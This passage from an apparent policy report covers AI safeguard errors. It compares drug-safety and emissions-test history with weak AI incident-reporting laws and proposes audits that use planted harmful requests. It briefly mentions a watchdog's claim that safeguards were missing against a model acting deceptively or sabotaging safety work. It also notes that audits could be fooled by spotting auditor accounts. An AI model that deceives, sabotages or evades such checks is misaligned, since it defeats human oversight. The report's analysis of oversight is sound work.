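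A lower threshold might have prompted a warning in that case. It would also send the police to the homes of novelists and people with disturbing but harmless fantasies, which is a far worse error than wrongly refusing to answer a question. Because the decision is so difficult, a company should not be the only one to set the threshold or review how well it works.

### Why a company's own account is not enough

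An AI company soon loses customers if its safeguards block legitimate requests. When they fail to catch misuse, the harm usually falls on someone else, such as a hospital that has its files encrypted by ransomware and never learns which model was used to write it. The company therefore has a stronger commercial reason to look for wrongly blocked requests than for missed misuse.

Anthropic's announcements are consistent with this. It advertised reductions of 85%, 60% and 55% in various measures of blocking during 2026, but did not publish an estimate of how much misuse got through in real use. An innocent explanation is that misses are much harder to count. Some misses also do the company serious harm, as when the bypass reported in June led to 19 days without Fable 5. But that happened because outsiders found the bypass and told the government, and a miss that only the company knows about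 does it no harm.

Some safeguards also protect the company's business. Anthropic says its frontier-development category covers help with competing AI models, which its commercial terms restrict. A false positive in this category slows a potential rival. Anthropic may still have good safety reasons for the rule, but because it benefits from these mistakes, outsiders have more reason to check how accurately it applies the rule.

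### Vioxx and the duty to report

The painkiller Vioxx shows what can happen when a company holds the evidence about its product and has a financial interest in how people interpret it. The FDA approved Merck's drug in 1999. In a trial of about 8,000 patients published the next year, those on Vioxx had roughly four times as many heart attacks as those on naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck argued that naproxen had protected the heart, an explanation that suited the company and that the trial could not rule out because it had no placebo group.

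The FDA could not order a new label, so it had to negotiate the wording with Merck. Merck added information about the heart attacks to the label in April 2002. It withdrew Vioxx in September 2004, after another trial found about twice as many heart attacks, strokes and similar events on the drug as on placebo. Graham and colleagues (2005) estimated that the drug had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 additional cases of serious heart disease in the United States. Ross and colleagues (2009) later pooled Merck's placebo-controlled trials and found that those completed by the end of 2000 already showed an increased risk.

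Congress responded in 2007 with the law that also led to Sentinel and the restricted-access programmes. The law let the FDA order label changes and require new studies after approving a drug. It also made companies post the results of many trials in a public database, so that outsiders could do the kind of analysis that had come too late in the case of Vioxx.

When an American drug company learns of a possible side effect that is serious and missing from the drug's label, it has 15 days to report it to the FDA, whether or not it believes the drug was responsible. FDA inspectors can check the company's files for cases it failed to send. A similar reporting rule would be especially useful for AI, because a company that has to report only the harms it accepts responsibility for can withhold the most important evidence.

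### What the law requires of AI companies

Several laws and agreements now require AI companies to report on their safety, but the incident-reporting rules cover only the most serious events.

| Rule | Position in December 2026 | What companies must do | Figures on overblocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Not required |
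| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Report safety incidents within 72 hours | Not required |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | Voluntary way to comply with the AI Act | Report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Not required |
| EU Digital Services Act | In force | Publish regular reports on content moderation | Error rates for automated moderation, where the Act applies |
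| White House accord | Voluntary | Hire outside auditors by December 31 | None announced |

Under SB 53, an event is a critical safety incident mainly if it involves death or injury, or harm from a "catastrophic risk." A catastrophic risk is a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. For cyberattacks, the model must also have acted without meaningful human oversight. A criminal who used Fable 5 to write ransomware and extort $10 million from a hospital would therefore probably not trigger a report. Neither would a jailbreak that a company closed before anyone used it.

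The law also requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Fortune (2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking this rule with GPT-5.3-Codex, the model whose filter had wrongly flagged users. The group argued that OpenAI's framework required special protections against the model itself behaving deceptively or sabotaging safety work, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but admitted that the wording was ambiguous. A company that writes its own standard benefits from vague wording, because regulators will struggle to prove a violation.

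Under the EU code, companies have two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for serious security breaches, ten for deaths and 15 for other serious harm. The code also calls for companies to give independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with few safeguards. This access could help evaluators test what a filter holds back, but they would need a separate set of harmless requests to measure what it blocks by mistake.

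### Does the Digital Services Act cover chatbots?

The Digital Services Act comes closest to requiring figures on overblocking. It was written mainly for services that carry other people's content, and their regular transparency reports must include indicators of how accurate automated moderation is and how often it may be wrong. If such a service removes a user's post or suspends an account, it must give reasons. Online platforms, which spread users' content to the public, must also accept complaints about these decisions for at least six months, and cannot let software alone decide the complaints. Users who disagree with the outcome can go to a certified outside dispute body.

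These rules apply only partly to AI assistants. Blocking a private answer from Claude is different from removing another user's post. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) accepts that the Act covers some parts of the Claude website but not others. It describes the model's training and its prompt classifiers as protections that also apply outside the Act's scope, and notes that the official reporting templates do not always suit a service like Claude. A student in Paris whose biology question triggers a fallback probably cannot rely on the Act to get an explanation or an appeal.

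It is less clear how the Act applies to products that combine a chatbot with a search engine or a social network. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 2025. The European Commission can impose the Act's strictest duties on services with at least 45 million, including a yearly independent audit and data access for approved researchers. Even if it does, an auditor might examine which websites the search feature leaves out but not which questions the model refuses to answer. Grok's posts on X are easier to classify, because X publishes them to other users.

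No rule in the table clearly requires a company to publish how often its assistant blocks legitimate requests. A company could meet all its incident-reporting duties even if its filter blocked every question from a hospital laboratory.

### Outside auditors

Reuters reported on December 3, 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed with the White House to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until January 31, so the first auditors may start work before anyone has settled what they should check. They could usefully begin by measuring how often a filter misses misuse and how often it blocks legitimate requests.

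*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes giving auditors deep access to AI companies' non-public information and grading each audit by how much assurance it provides. The tests of Fable 5 showed that outsiders who can only send questions can find overblocking but learn little about the company's other users. An auditor with access to the logs could have experts review a random sample of blocks, then publish the share that were wrong in each subject.

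Misses are too rare for random sampling to find, but an auditor could have testers open ordinary accounts and send harmful requests whose correct treatment is known. If 20 of 400 got through, the estimated miss rate would be 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.1% to 7.6%. The testers could also record how long the company took to ban each account. The result would depend on how closely the test requests resembled those of real attackers, so the auditor would need to keep adding methods found in recent investigations.

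The company must not be able to recognise the test. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed laboratory emissions tests for years because their software detected the test and cut pollution only while it was running. Independent measurements on the road helped to expose the deception. An AI company that knew which accounts belonged to its auditors could apply a stricter filter to those accounts and leave the public's filter unchanged.

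Privacy is the most serious objection to letting auditors read real conversations. Users did not share their medical symptoms or unreleased code with an auditing firm, and some business customers bar even Anthropic's staff from reading their traffic. The planted requests avoid this problem because they contain no user data. Auditors could review the sample of blocks on the company's own systems and take away only totals, much as the FDA's Sentinel network leaves medical records with the insurers. Customers who keep their own logs would have to agree to take part, and those with something to hide would refuse.

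Publishing the results also creates a security risk. If a table showed that a filter misses 12% of requests for one kind of malware, attackers would know where to concentrate. The auditor could give the exact figures to the company and a government testing body, and publish broad ranges after the company has had time to fix the worst gaps. The planted requests and successful jailbreaks would be worth stealing, so the auditor would need strong security. Figures on overblocking are much safer to publish, since any attacker with an account can already see what the filter blocks.

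The expense is a weak objection for a large company. If a quarterly audit covered 500 blocks and 400 planted requests in each of three fields, and two experts each spent ten minutes on every item, the reviews would take 900 hours, or about two people working full time. Writing realistic requests about biological weapons would take more effort and need rarer skills. A small developer might reasonably share a test set with others or have audits less often.

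The auditor should also check both whether each block followed the company's written rule and whether the blocked work was legitimate. If the auditor checked only against the rule, the company could lower its reported error rate by changing the rule to forbid more.

An auditor that the company chooses and pays has a reason to avoid embarrassing it. In 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, Congress addressed the same problem in financial auditing. It barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the listed companies they audit, and gave the power to hire and dismiss auditors to independent board members instead of the managers whose accounts the auditors check. AI companies could adopt both rules before their auditors start work, without waiting for a law.
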